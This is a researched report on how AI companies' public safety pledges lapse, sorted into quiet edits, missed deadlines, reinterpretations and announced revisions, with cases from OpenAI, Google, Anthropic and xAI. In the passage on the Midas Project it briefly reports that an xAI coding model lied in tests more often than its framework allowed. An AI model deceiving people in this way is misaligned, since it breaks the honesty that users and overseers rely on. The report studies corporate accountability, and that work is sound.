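# How AI company pledges fail: quiet edits, missed deadlines, reinterpretation and announced revision

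## What counts as an AI company pledge, and in what ways can one fail?

AI companies make public promises about how they will test, release and restrict their models, and they sometimes drop those promises. A company may do so without telling anyone, by deleting a sentence from a web page. It may also announce in a blog post that it is withdrawing a policy, as Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, did when it rewrote its main safety policy that February.

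A pledge is a company's public commitment about its future conduct, whether or not the law enforces it. Pledges matter a lot in AI because governments have relied on them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that much of global AI policy centres on voluntary action by large companies. Where legislatures have passed laws, they have mostly built on the same pledges. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) to publish a safety framework and follow it. The companies still write the frameworks themselves, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

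Many corporate statements about the future are not pledges. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risk, contains both pledges and weaker statements. Anthropic commits to publishing reports on the risks of its models, which is a pledge. It also sets goals for its safety work, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its progress publicly. Anthropic would break that promise by failing to grade its progress publicly, but not simply by missing a goal. Its recommendations for the whole industry are not pledges, since Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

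### The kinds of pledge, and who holds the text

A mission statement is the broadest kind of pledge. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, opens its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with the aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". A mission statement has no deadline or test, so it is hard to violate. A company's leadership can also easily reword it on the company's web site and in its corporate documents.

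A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a company's models. The company publishes it on its website and can change it without anyone else's agreement, though a large customer may press for changes. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its policy, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* in The Indian Express. Anthropic had said its policies ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal activities.

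Safety frameworks are the most detailed kind of pledge. In them, a developer describes how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for further safeguards. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, all with some provision for updating it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Each company publishes the text on its own site and decides who may change it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives regulators or customers a vote. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory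 Group may review safety decisions and a board committee may oversee them, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

A developer may also keep two documents, so anyone checking a pledge has to know which one contains it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It also kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond current law.

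A commitment to a government differs in practice because the government holds the text, so the company cannot edit it. The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also has a dated log of updates, including one for February 2025, when further companies signed.

The promise to publish a model card or system card, a document that reports a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, is usually part of a safety framework or a commitment to a government. Whoever controls that framework or commitment therefore also controls the promise.

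### What companies have promised governments

Seven companies gave the US government eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, as recorded in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full list is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The signatories undertook to:

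1. red-team their models, that is, attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and with one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. give outsiders a reason to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell whether audio or images came from an AI system;
6. report publicly on what each model can do, where it fails and which uses suit it;
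7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Many later disputes about model cards trace back to the sixth commitment. The companies promised a report for "all new significant model public releases within scope", covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and the results of adversarial tests. They did not define "significant" or say how soon after a release its report was due.

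The scope of the commitments is also unclear. In the July text, commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. Wang and colleagues note that the September version instead sets the threshold at the signing company's own most advanced model. The September wording would therefore cover a model that beat its maker's previous best but trailed a rival's, while the July wording would not. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, so when they end is also open to argument. Wang and colleagues found the language so vague that they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company.

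The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are more demanding. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen original signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep risks below them. If no mitigation could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it at all. The signatories also promised to adhere to these commitments and to be open about how they carried them out, except where disclosure would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

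In the Seoul text, the signatories acknowledged that their approaches might evolve and promised that, if they did, they would "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". On a plain reading, a signatory that weakens its framework without announcing it breaks both the pledge it edited and the one it made in Seoul. The Seoul promise does not cover mission statements or usage policies.

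### A procedure for sorting failures

Missing text does not prove that a pledge failed, because a company may remove a pledge after keeping it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the company's former goals, which makes this easy to check for Anthropic. One goal, with a target date of 1 January 2027, concerned a system for finding ways around the company's safeguards. Anthropic records that it completed the goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the current list on 19 October.

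Where a pledge has stopped binding the company, or the company has not done what it promised, a few questions settle the mode of failure:

1. Do the words of the obligation still stand? If they do, go to question 3.
2. The company has removed or weakened the words. Did it say so publicly? If it did, this is an *announced revision*. If it did not, this is a *quiet edit*.
3. The words stand. Does the company claim to comply, on a reading or definition narrower than the ordinary or earlier one? If so, this is a *reinterpretation*.
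4. The company makes no such claim. Has the time for performance passed without the promised act? Then this is a *missed deadline*.

Quiet edits and missed deadlines are both forms of *silent lapse*, in which a pledge stops operating and the company does not mention it.

A hypothetical company pledges that "we will publish a safety report within 30 days of release". It releases a model on 1 March, so the report is due on 31 March.

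| Outcome | What the company does | What an outsider can find on 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet edit | On 20 March it changes "within 30 days" to "in due course" and tells nobody | A page with no deadline and no sign that there ever was one |
| Announced revision | On 20 March it posts a notice that the period is now 90 days, because testing takes longer than it expected | The old period, the new period and the reason |
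| Reinterpretation | It publishes nothing, and says that the model is a "preview" and so has had no "release" | The original sentence, no report, and a claim that none is due |
| Missed deadline | It publishes nothing and offers no explanation | The original sentence and no report |

In all four cases, the public has no report on 1 April. A pledge can also fail in more than one way, one after another. If the company misses the date and then deletes the sentence on 10 April, it has missed a deadline and made a quiet edit, and the record should include both.

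A deadline can be an event as well as a calendar date. When a developer promises safeguards before release, the release is the deadline. A flat prohibition fits the "missed deadline" category less well. A company might promise never to sell to a certain kind of customer, then do so while leaving the pledge unchanged and offering no excuse. Its conduct contradicts the published pledge, but "missed deadline" is a strained name for this because nothing was late.

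### How much notice the company gave

The mode of failure and the amount of notice are separate measurements. The company with the "preview" could slip a new definition of "release" into a help page, or it could announce the definition a month ahead. Both would be reinterpretations. A five-step scale captures the difference:

1. No notice. The company alters or deletes the text in place.
2. The company posts new text, perhaps with a new version number, and does not comment on what changed.
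3. The change appears only in a changelog or a redline (a marked-up comparison of two versions).
4. The company names the change in a public summary.
5. The company announces the change, with reasons, before it takes effect.

A change of text at step 1 or 2 is a quiet edit, and one at step 4 or 5 is an announced revision. Step 3 is borderline because the company has disclosed the change, but only to people who open the document and read to the end. Reporting the step is more informative than arguing over the label.

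Within each kind of failure, real cases range from silent to openly disclosed. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to guard against, and it logged the change. It also disclosed a missed deadline on the page that lists its policy's versions, where it says it once finished a round of evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

A company's own rules may require less notice of changes than it usually gives. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy on or before the effective date and recording the differences in a changelog, which guarantees only step 3. For the February 2026 rewrite it also published its reasons, but on the day the new version took effect, so the rewrite falls just short of step 5. OpenAI came closer that August, when it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite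 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Scoring each provision separately is also more useful than scoring the document as a whole. In its March 2025 update, Anthropic adopted a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds and dropped an older one to define the next level's evaluations in advance. The changelog lists both changes, but the summary on the web page includes only the new commitment.

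An announced revision counts as a failure only for the obligations it removes or weakens. In April 2026 Anthropic tightened its policy by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Other revisions improve some parts of a policy and weaken others. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its framework divided safety experts. Several commended the company for publishing it and noted improvements, although OpenAI had loosened an earlier promise not to release any model above "medium risk".

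### The Midas Project's division

The Midas Project, which tracks policy changes and violations at the major AI companies on its Watchtower dashboard, sorts the same events differently. Gallagher divides the failures into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. Her examples of evading are OpenAI, which called its own framework's wording ambiguous, and Google, which said that an earlier model's evaluations covered an updated one. Both are reinterpretations. Changing the rules covers any alteration of the text, so it includes both quiet edits and announced revisions. Her example is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

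The two schemes differ over Gallagher's category "Ignoring", where she places xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for two reasons. xAI published a full framework six months late, which is a missed deadline. It also released a coding model that lied more often in tests than the framework allowed. But xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, and under the procedure above, a company's narrow reading counts as reinterpretation, however weak it is. This is a real weakness of sorting by what the company claims, since a bad excuse changes the label. Gallagher's category reflects her judgement that the excuse fails, but her scheme does not account for whether a company gave notice.

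One of her complaints fits none of the four modes. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law and left the fuller promises in its voluntary policy. No pledge lapsed at that point, but the legal duty applied to the weaker document.

### Why the mode matters

How a pledge fails determines who can find out about it, when, and what they can say in reply. After a quiet edit, only someone with an old copy can prove that the promise existed. Wang and colleagues found while gathering evidence that companies often deprecate documents on their websites, so the proof may depend on collections such as METR's *Published company policies*, which lists every version of Anthropic's policy from 1.0 to 3.4. The edit may go unnoticed for months, or forever, and critics who do notice it are arguing about a text that the company no longer displays.

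A missed deadline is easy to detect if the pledge had a date. Anyone can ask for the promised document the next day, and the company can still produce it late. A reinterpretation is harder to detect because outsiders have to know both what the company did and what the pledge's words used to mean, and the company may disclose its new reading only after releasing the model. The dispute is then over what the pledge means, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle it before a model is released.

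When a company announces a revision, everyone learns of it at once and critics can dispute the company's reasons. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakening without change logs and justifications. Announcing a revision does not settle whether the company did wrong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanked Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises, but said in the same passage that it had broken promises people relied on.

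## When have AI companies changed a pledge's text without saying so?

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses. This is the best-documented quiet edit at an AI company. Four other cases are less clear because in each, the company told the public something about the change or the pledge still appeared somewhere else.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

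Until that January, OpenAI's list of forbidden uses included both weapons development and "military and warfare", Army Technology reported. The new policy instead had a general rule against using the service to "harm yourself or others", with developing or using weapons as an example. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* includes screenshots of both versions, which confirm the change.

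OpenAI still barred customers from building weapons with its models, but it dropped the prohibition beside that one. On a plain reading, the old policy also stopped an army from using ChatGPT to translate documents or plan supply routes. The new policy did not obviously rule out those uses.

OpenAI said in a banner on its *Usage policies* page that it had updated the policies "to be more readable" and had added guidance for particular services. The changelog entry for 10 January 2024, preserved in a later copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), gives much the same account, and neither notice mentions military use.

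The Intercept made the edit public two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Palazzolo writes in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change had mostly gone unnoticed until then, and that the narrower rule could open the lucrative defence market to OpenAI.

OpenAI gave two explanations. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He would not comment on whether the rule against harming others excluded military use in general. In a later statement quoted by Army Technology, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools. The spokesperson said that the old policy had not made clear whether such work was allowed, and that the update was meant to clarify this.

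These two explanations are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI only wanted a more readable page, it removed the military ban as a side effect. More likely, it wanted room for work like the DARPA project, which the old text put in doubt. In that case, removing the ban was a purpose of the edit, and the banner left it out.

The edit belongs at step 2 of the notice scale, since OpenAI posted new text without commenting on the part that mattered. Even that placement is a little generous, because readers who are told that the page is now more readable have less reason to compare it with the old version than readers who find a new version with no explanation.

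### Google's weapons pledge

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. The principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that has no such list. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A weapons contract could meet that standard, because international law permits many weapons.

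Google announced the new principles the same day. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They did not mention that Google had removed the list of forbidden applications. Bloomberg spotted the missing passage, and when TechCrunch asked for comment, Google pointed to the blog post.

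The document as a whole and the weapons pledge get different scores. Google announced that it had new principles and explained its thinking, which is step 4. Its notice about the weapons pledge was at step 2, because Google gave reasons for a change in the post without stating what the change was.

Google's change is still a weaker case of concealment than OpenAI's. Google left its 2018 post online, including the old list, and added a note at the top directing readers to the updated principles, so anyone could compare the two without an archive. The reasons in the blog post, competition between states and national security, are also clearly relevant to weapons, while OpenAI's stated reason, readability, was not.

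### Anthropic's White House commitments

In early March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its transparency hub, the part of its website where it reports on its safety practices. Anthropic had posted no notice of the change. The removed text listed promises from the 2023 agreement, including those to share information about risks and to research bias.

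TechCrunch reported the removal, and Anthropic replied that it still stood by the voluntary commitments and that the hub still reflected its progress on them. It said it would add a section that cited the commitments directly, to prevent confusion.

Other documents support Anthropic's reply. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it continued to maintain the White House commitments. In the October 2024 version, it wrote that the policy helped satisfy them and linked to the agreement on the White House website. Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, weeks after the removal, kept that sentence but linked to the National Archives' copy of the Biden White House site instead. Anthropic would have had little reason to update the link if it were trying to hide the agreement.

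Anthropic edited only its own restatement of the pledge, since the US government holds the original. The removal was a quiet edit, but it didn't end the obligation, which the company reaffirmed when asked. A dead link was still a poor excuse for removing the whole passage, since version 2.1 fixed the link with a new address.

### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's non-profit parent describes its mission each year on Form 990, the public tax return that American charities file. In its return for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, filed in November 2025, OpenAI removed "safely" and the clause about financial return, and described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

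In a February 2026 article for The Conversation, Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, pointed out the missing word. OpenAI had filed the new wording without comment, so this case is also step 2.

A good innocent explanation is that OpenAI may have replaced an odd variant of its mission statement with its standard text. The shorter sentence closely follows the mission statement in OpenAI's 2018 charter, and OpenAI used the same phrase in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, months before it filed the return. Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI also promises to try to build safe AGI.

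The deletion of the clause about money is harder to explain as tidying. In October 2025, shortly before the filing, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, in which investors hold ordinary shares. This made a promise to work unconstrained by financial return awkward. A mission statement is hard to breach in either wording, so the edit matters more as a sign of the company's priorities than as the loss of a protection.

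### Anthropic's promise to define the next safety level

The hardest case to classify is a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy used a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. In September 2023 Anthropic placed its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. It had written rules for ASL-3 but had only speculative ideas about ASL-4, and thought detailed rules written so far ahead would not last.

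Anthropic made what it called an iterative commitment. It would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, finish defining ASL-4 before its models reached ASL-3, and do the same for each later level. In a more exact second passage, Anthropic committed to defining the evaluations for ASL-4 before it first trained ASL-3 models, and those for ASL-5 before it trained ASL-4 models. This kept the tests one level ahead of the models. Without the commitment, a developer could train a model well past ASL-3 and have no agreed way to tell whether it had also passed ASL-4.

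Anthropic changed the promise in two stages:

| Version | The promise about the next level | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Define ASL-4 evaluations before training ASL-3 models, then ASL-5 before ASL-4, and so forth | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Add the thresholds for ASL-4 to the policy, and assess any model that passes an ASL-3 threshold against them before deploying it | A changelog that covers other changes and omits this one |
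| 2.1, March 2025 | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards, and describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reaches it | A changelog entry that states the old promise is dropped, and why; a web summary that omits this |

Anthropic had thus removed the general promise from the text more than five months before it acknowledged doing so. Version 2.0 kept a narrower promise that covered ASL-4 but no later level, and moved the deadline from training to deployment.

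Anthropic did not mention the 2023 promise in its October 2024 changelog. It explained there that "ASL" would now refer only to sets of safeguards, not to models as well, and that it would stop relying on evaluations specified in advance. A careful reader who remembered the promise might have worked out from this that it no longer fitted the scheme. Anthropic presented its list as "the most notable changes", although in the body of the same document it committed to recording any differences from the prior draft.

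In the March 2025 document, by contrast, Anthropic disclosed the change from the start, not later in response to critics. A copy of version 2.1 saved on 2 April 2025, two days after that version took effect, includes Anthropic's statement that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so defining a whole next level would add needless complexity. The text is the same in a copy from 13 April, and the current changelog repeats the entry.

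In its web summary, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and, unlike in the changelog, mentioned only the new commitment. The summary's sentence about that commitment matches the opening of the changelog paragraph almost word for word, but the summary omits the next sentence, in which Anthropic drops the old promise.

The omission became public in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the company had promised to define ASL-4 by then, and wrote that it had quietly retreated from that promise. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and referred him to the October 2024 revision. Lovely later corrected his article to say that the version history did not flag the removal, but that a redline linked from the same page discussed it. The page now links a redline for version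 2.2 but not for version 2.1, so readers looking for the explanation have to go to the changelog at the end of the policy.

Lovely was right to correct the article, because Anthropic had disclosed the change and given a reason. But the disclosure came five and a half months after the edit, in a place where few people would look, so the October 2024 change is still most fairly described as a quiet edit. It belongs at step 2, and the March 2025 acknowledgement belongs at step 3.

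How much the public lost is also in dispute. Anthropic told Lovely that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, and version 2.1 does contain candidate thresholds, such as the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. Lovely answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign" evaluations, which test whether a model is getting close to a threshold, and the policy had none for ASL-4. The policy also didn't specify the ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it planned to explain the ASL-4 standards in a future update.

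Anthropic could reply that even under the old promise, the deadline had not clearly arrived, because it applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before deciding whether the model needed them. That is a fair reading of the 2023 text, which tied the deadline to models that trigger the ASL-3 evaluations, but it would let a company delay the deadline by staying undecided.

Anthropic has since also loosened its rule about notice. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, it promised to update the public policy before any change took effect. In version 3.4, it can publish a change on the day it takes effect. No changelog entry mentions this difference, although the entry for version 3.0, the openly announced rewrite of February 2026, refers readers to a separate post for a summary of changes.

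### How outsiders detect an edit

People usually look for dated copies of a web page in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public library of saved pages. Its crawlers visit pages at irregular intervals, and anyone can use it to save a page.

If two copies differ, the text changed at some point between their dates. If a copy from 1 March contains a pledge and the next one, from 20 March, does not, the company could have removed it on any day in between. A version that was online only from 5 to 10 March would appear in neither copy.

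To narrow down when an edit was made, a program can fetch the page on a schedule, strip out menus and other clutter, and mark every passage that has changed since the last visit. Open Terms Archive does this for generative AI companies in a collection connected with a research lab at the University of Bremen. It checks 56 documents from 12 services twice a day, so it can date an edit to within about half a day.

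That collection started on 11 November 2025, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made the website edits described above. It runs on a server in Bremen and records terms for the European Union, so it could miss a change a company makes only to the text it shows Americans. Tracking can also break when a company redesigns its site, and Open Terms Archive asks volunteers to help restore lost documents.

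Software is good at catching a sentence deleted from an otherwise unchanged page. It is much less useful when a page is completely rewritten, because it marks almost every line as changed. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in such a rewrite, and a person still had to read the new policy to notice that the ban was missing.

A company's own redlines would help most with large rewrites, but Anthropic does not provide them for versions 2.0 and 3.0, its two most extensive revisions. Its page of versions links redlines for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.4. A redline of a document rewritten from scratch may be close to unreadable, however, so a written list of dropped commitments would be more useful in those cases.

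The Midas Project's Watchtower relies on people to judge which changes matter. It caught the White House removal within about a week. The Midas Project is a campaigning group, so its description of a change is best read alongside the old and new texts. News reporters and academics found the other cases, apparently by reading documents that few others had read closely.

All these methods work only if somebody saved the page before the edit. They miss documents behind a login, contracts with individual customers and pages that no archive had saved. Site owners can also ask the Internet Archive to exclude their pages, which would remove the old copies from public view.

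None of them works for spoken promises. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, has recounted a conversation in October 2022 with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Branwen came away with the impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly had the same impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best models available. Some employees later said the company had never made an explicit commitment.

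This report doesn't count a private assurance as a pledge, but the dispute would be much the same if Amodei had spoken at a conference. A recording could settle what he said but not when the company stopped meaning it, because there would be no page whose edits could show the change.

### Maintenance or concealment?

Companies reword and merge their policies for ordinary reasons. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025), OpenAI combined two sets of rules into one in February 2023 and adopted a single set for all its products in October 2025. Links break when a government changes hands. A web editor may cut a line without knowing that anyone outside the company regards it as a promise. A missing sentence therefore proves that the text changed, but it is little evidence of why.

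The best evidence that an unannounced edit was innocent is another current document that contains the same obligation. Anthropic could point to its Responsible Scaling Policy after it removed the White House commitments. OpenAI had no comparable text after it edited its rule on military use, and its spokesperson would not say whether the new rule covered the same uses.

It also helps to ask whether the company's reason explains why it removed those particular words. Merging two lists into one rule explains why a policy gets shorter, but not why OpenAI kept weapons as an example and left out the military, since the phrase "military and warfare" is short and easy to read.

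OpenAI's changelog for the same document used to be more specific. In November 2022, according to a repost of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), the company told developers that they no longer had to register their applications and that it would use automated and manual monitoring instead. The January 2024 entry did not specify what was being dropped or what would replace it, although that change was of much wider interest.

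The timing of an edit can suggest a motive, as with the DARPA work and the "unconstrained" clause, but timing alone is weak evidence, because a large company nearly always has some deal under way that an edit could help. How the company responds when caught is more informative. Anthropic promised to restore a reference to the commitments, while OpenAI defended its edit and gave a new reason for it.

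Outsiders can rarely establish intent from any of this. Internal messages might reveal it, but companies seldom release them. A company can easily prevent arguments about intent by naming what it has changed. OpenAI's more recent help-centre article *We’re updating our Usage Policies* lists the company's latest changes, including approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and when they take effect. A similar notice in January 2024 would have put the military edit at step 4.

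## What happens when a promised document or resource does not arrive on time?

When a company misses a deadline, the wording of its pledge doesn't change, but it is often hard to say when the deadline was. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each published safety documents between three weeks and six months late. In 2023, OpenAI promised a large share of its computing power to safety research. It reportedly never delivered that share, but it had set no schedule for doing so, so there is no specific date on which it failed to keep the pledge.

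For model cards and system cards, the delays below run from the day the public could first use the model. This starting point is a judgement, because the White House and Seoul commitments don't set a date. It follows the leading developers' usual practice and fits the purpose of the reports, which under the White House text include tests of a model's "fitness for deployment".

| What the company owed | Due | Arrived | Delay | What the company said meanwhile |
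|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: system card for deep research | 2 February 2025, at release | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Gave a journalist some details of its testing on request |
| Google: model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, at release | 16 April 2025; expanded by 27 June | 22 days; 94 days for the expanded card | A report was "forthcoming"; the release was "experimental" |
| xAI: safety framework | 10 February 2025 under the Seoul commitments; 10 or 20 May by xAI's own plan | Draft on 10 February; finished version on 20 August 2025 | 191 days; 102 or 92 days | It planned an update within three months |
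| xAI: model card for Grok 4 | July 2025, at release | About 20 August 2025 | At least 34 days | No answer to a reporter; an adviser said xAI had run tests |
| Google: new evaluation report for Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026, at release | None; a card for a newer model on 19 February | Never delivered | The older model's evaluations applied |
| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for alignment research | By July 2027, with no schedule | Reportedly 1–2% before the team closed in May 2024 | Cannot be counted | No comment to Fortune in 2024 |

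### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, according to Promptfoo (2025), a firm that tests the security of AI models. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no model card. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that the announcement did not mention safety.

At least three of Google's promises applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and a voluntary G7 code of conduct from October 2023, under which companies report their advanced systems' capabilities and limitations. The White House commitments cover only models beyond the industry frontier, but Gemini 2.5 Pro met that condition according to Google's own benchmark claims.

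On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the Gemini model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later Google called the release "experimental" and planned to publish the model card later, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Google had been one of the first companies to propose model cards, in 2019.

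Google published the six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. By then it was calling the model a "preview". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote a spokesperson who called any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

Google's defence depends on not counting an experimental release as a full release. According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage, and keeps some safety findings for a separate audit. Keeping those findings back is defensible, because the White House text lets companies withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. But the text covers "public releases" with no exception for experiments, and the public could already use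 the model through the developer site Google AI Studio and the Gemini Advanced subscription.

Within about a day, Google went from promising the card to arguing that it was not yet due, which changed the case from a missed deadline to a reinterpretation. Either way, the public waited 22 days for the card.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised reports on dangerous capabilities, one of them "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and complained that it lacked key results, such as whether testers could trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons.

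Google later expanded the card. The version last updated on 27 June (Google, 2025) covered the experimental release of 25 March, a preview version of 6 May and the generally available model, and referred readers to a longer technical report. This was roughly what Google had promised in April. People who had used the model since its first day waited 94 days for the fuller account.

The dispute continued into August, when 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name each model's outside testers and give the exact dates of their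 tests.

The lawmakers' first request would have closed the loophole Google used, because an experimental model open to the public would count as deployed. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had checked Gemini 2.5. Google had not answered when Fortune asked in April whether the institute had evaluated the model. But Nolan reports no new definition of deployment and no timetable.

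### xAI's framework and Grok 4

The Midas Project (2025) puts the Seoul deadline for xAI's safety framework at 10 February 2025. xAI posted a draft that day, which it expected to apply only to future models "not currently in development" (xAI, 2025). It planned to release an updated version "within three months", or by 10 May.

xAI's finished framework is dated 20 August 2025. Gallagher describes it as six months past a self-imposed deadline, while under xAI's own three-month plan it was about three months late. Both figures are right, because the framework came 191 days after the Seoul deadline and 102 days after the date given in xAI's draft.

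In a second draft, dated 20 February, xAI (2025) repeated the three-month sentence word for word. This adds a third possible due date, 20 May, which would shorten the delay to 92 days. xAI could not convincingly argue that the second draft was itself the promised update, because it still called the draft the "first draft iteration" and still said that an update was to come.

The fairest count depends on whether the February draft satisfied the Seoul promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company frameworks, included it among the published policies and labelled it a draft. The Midas Project counted xAI among the signatories that had fallen short. This view is more convincing, since the Seoul text requires risk thresholds and Gallagher describes xAI's draft as mostly placeholders. The Seoul promise was also firmer than xAI's statement that it "planned" an update. On this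 view, xAI missed a binding date in February and then overran its own estimate.

The extra months did not satisfy critics. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an AI Lab Watch blog post published about two weeks after the framework, argued that it would reduce risk very little. The framework does set some measurable limits. For example, xAI's models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before the company deploys them.

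xAI (2025) wrote only that it "may publish" certain types of information in future, including benchmark results that it would share with "relevant audiences" when it released major models. If xAI releases its next model without a public report, it will not miss any deadline in this document. The company has continued to revise the framework. In a December 2025 version, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's transparency law, and another version took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

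xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, while its finished framework was still overdue, so the public had neither the company's final rules nor its test results. xAI had not publicly joined the White House commitments, so the relevant pledge is the one it made in Seoul to report a model's capabilities and limitations. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) says xAI did not reply when asked whether a system card existed or would be published. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, posted that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

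According to AI Lab Watch, xAI published its first model card for any version of Grok together with the finished framework. Nolan's article appeared on 17 July, so the card was at least 34 days late.

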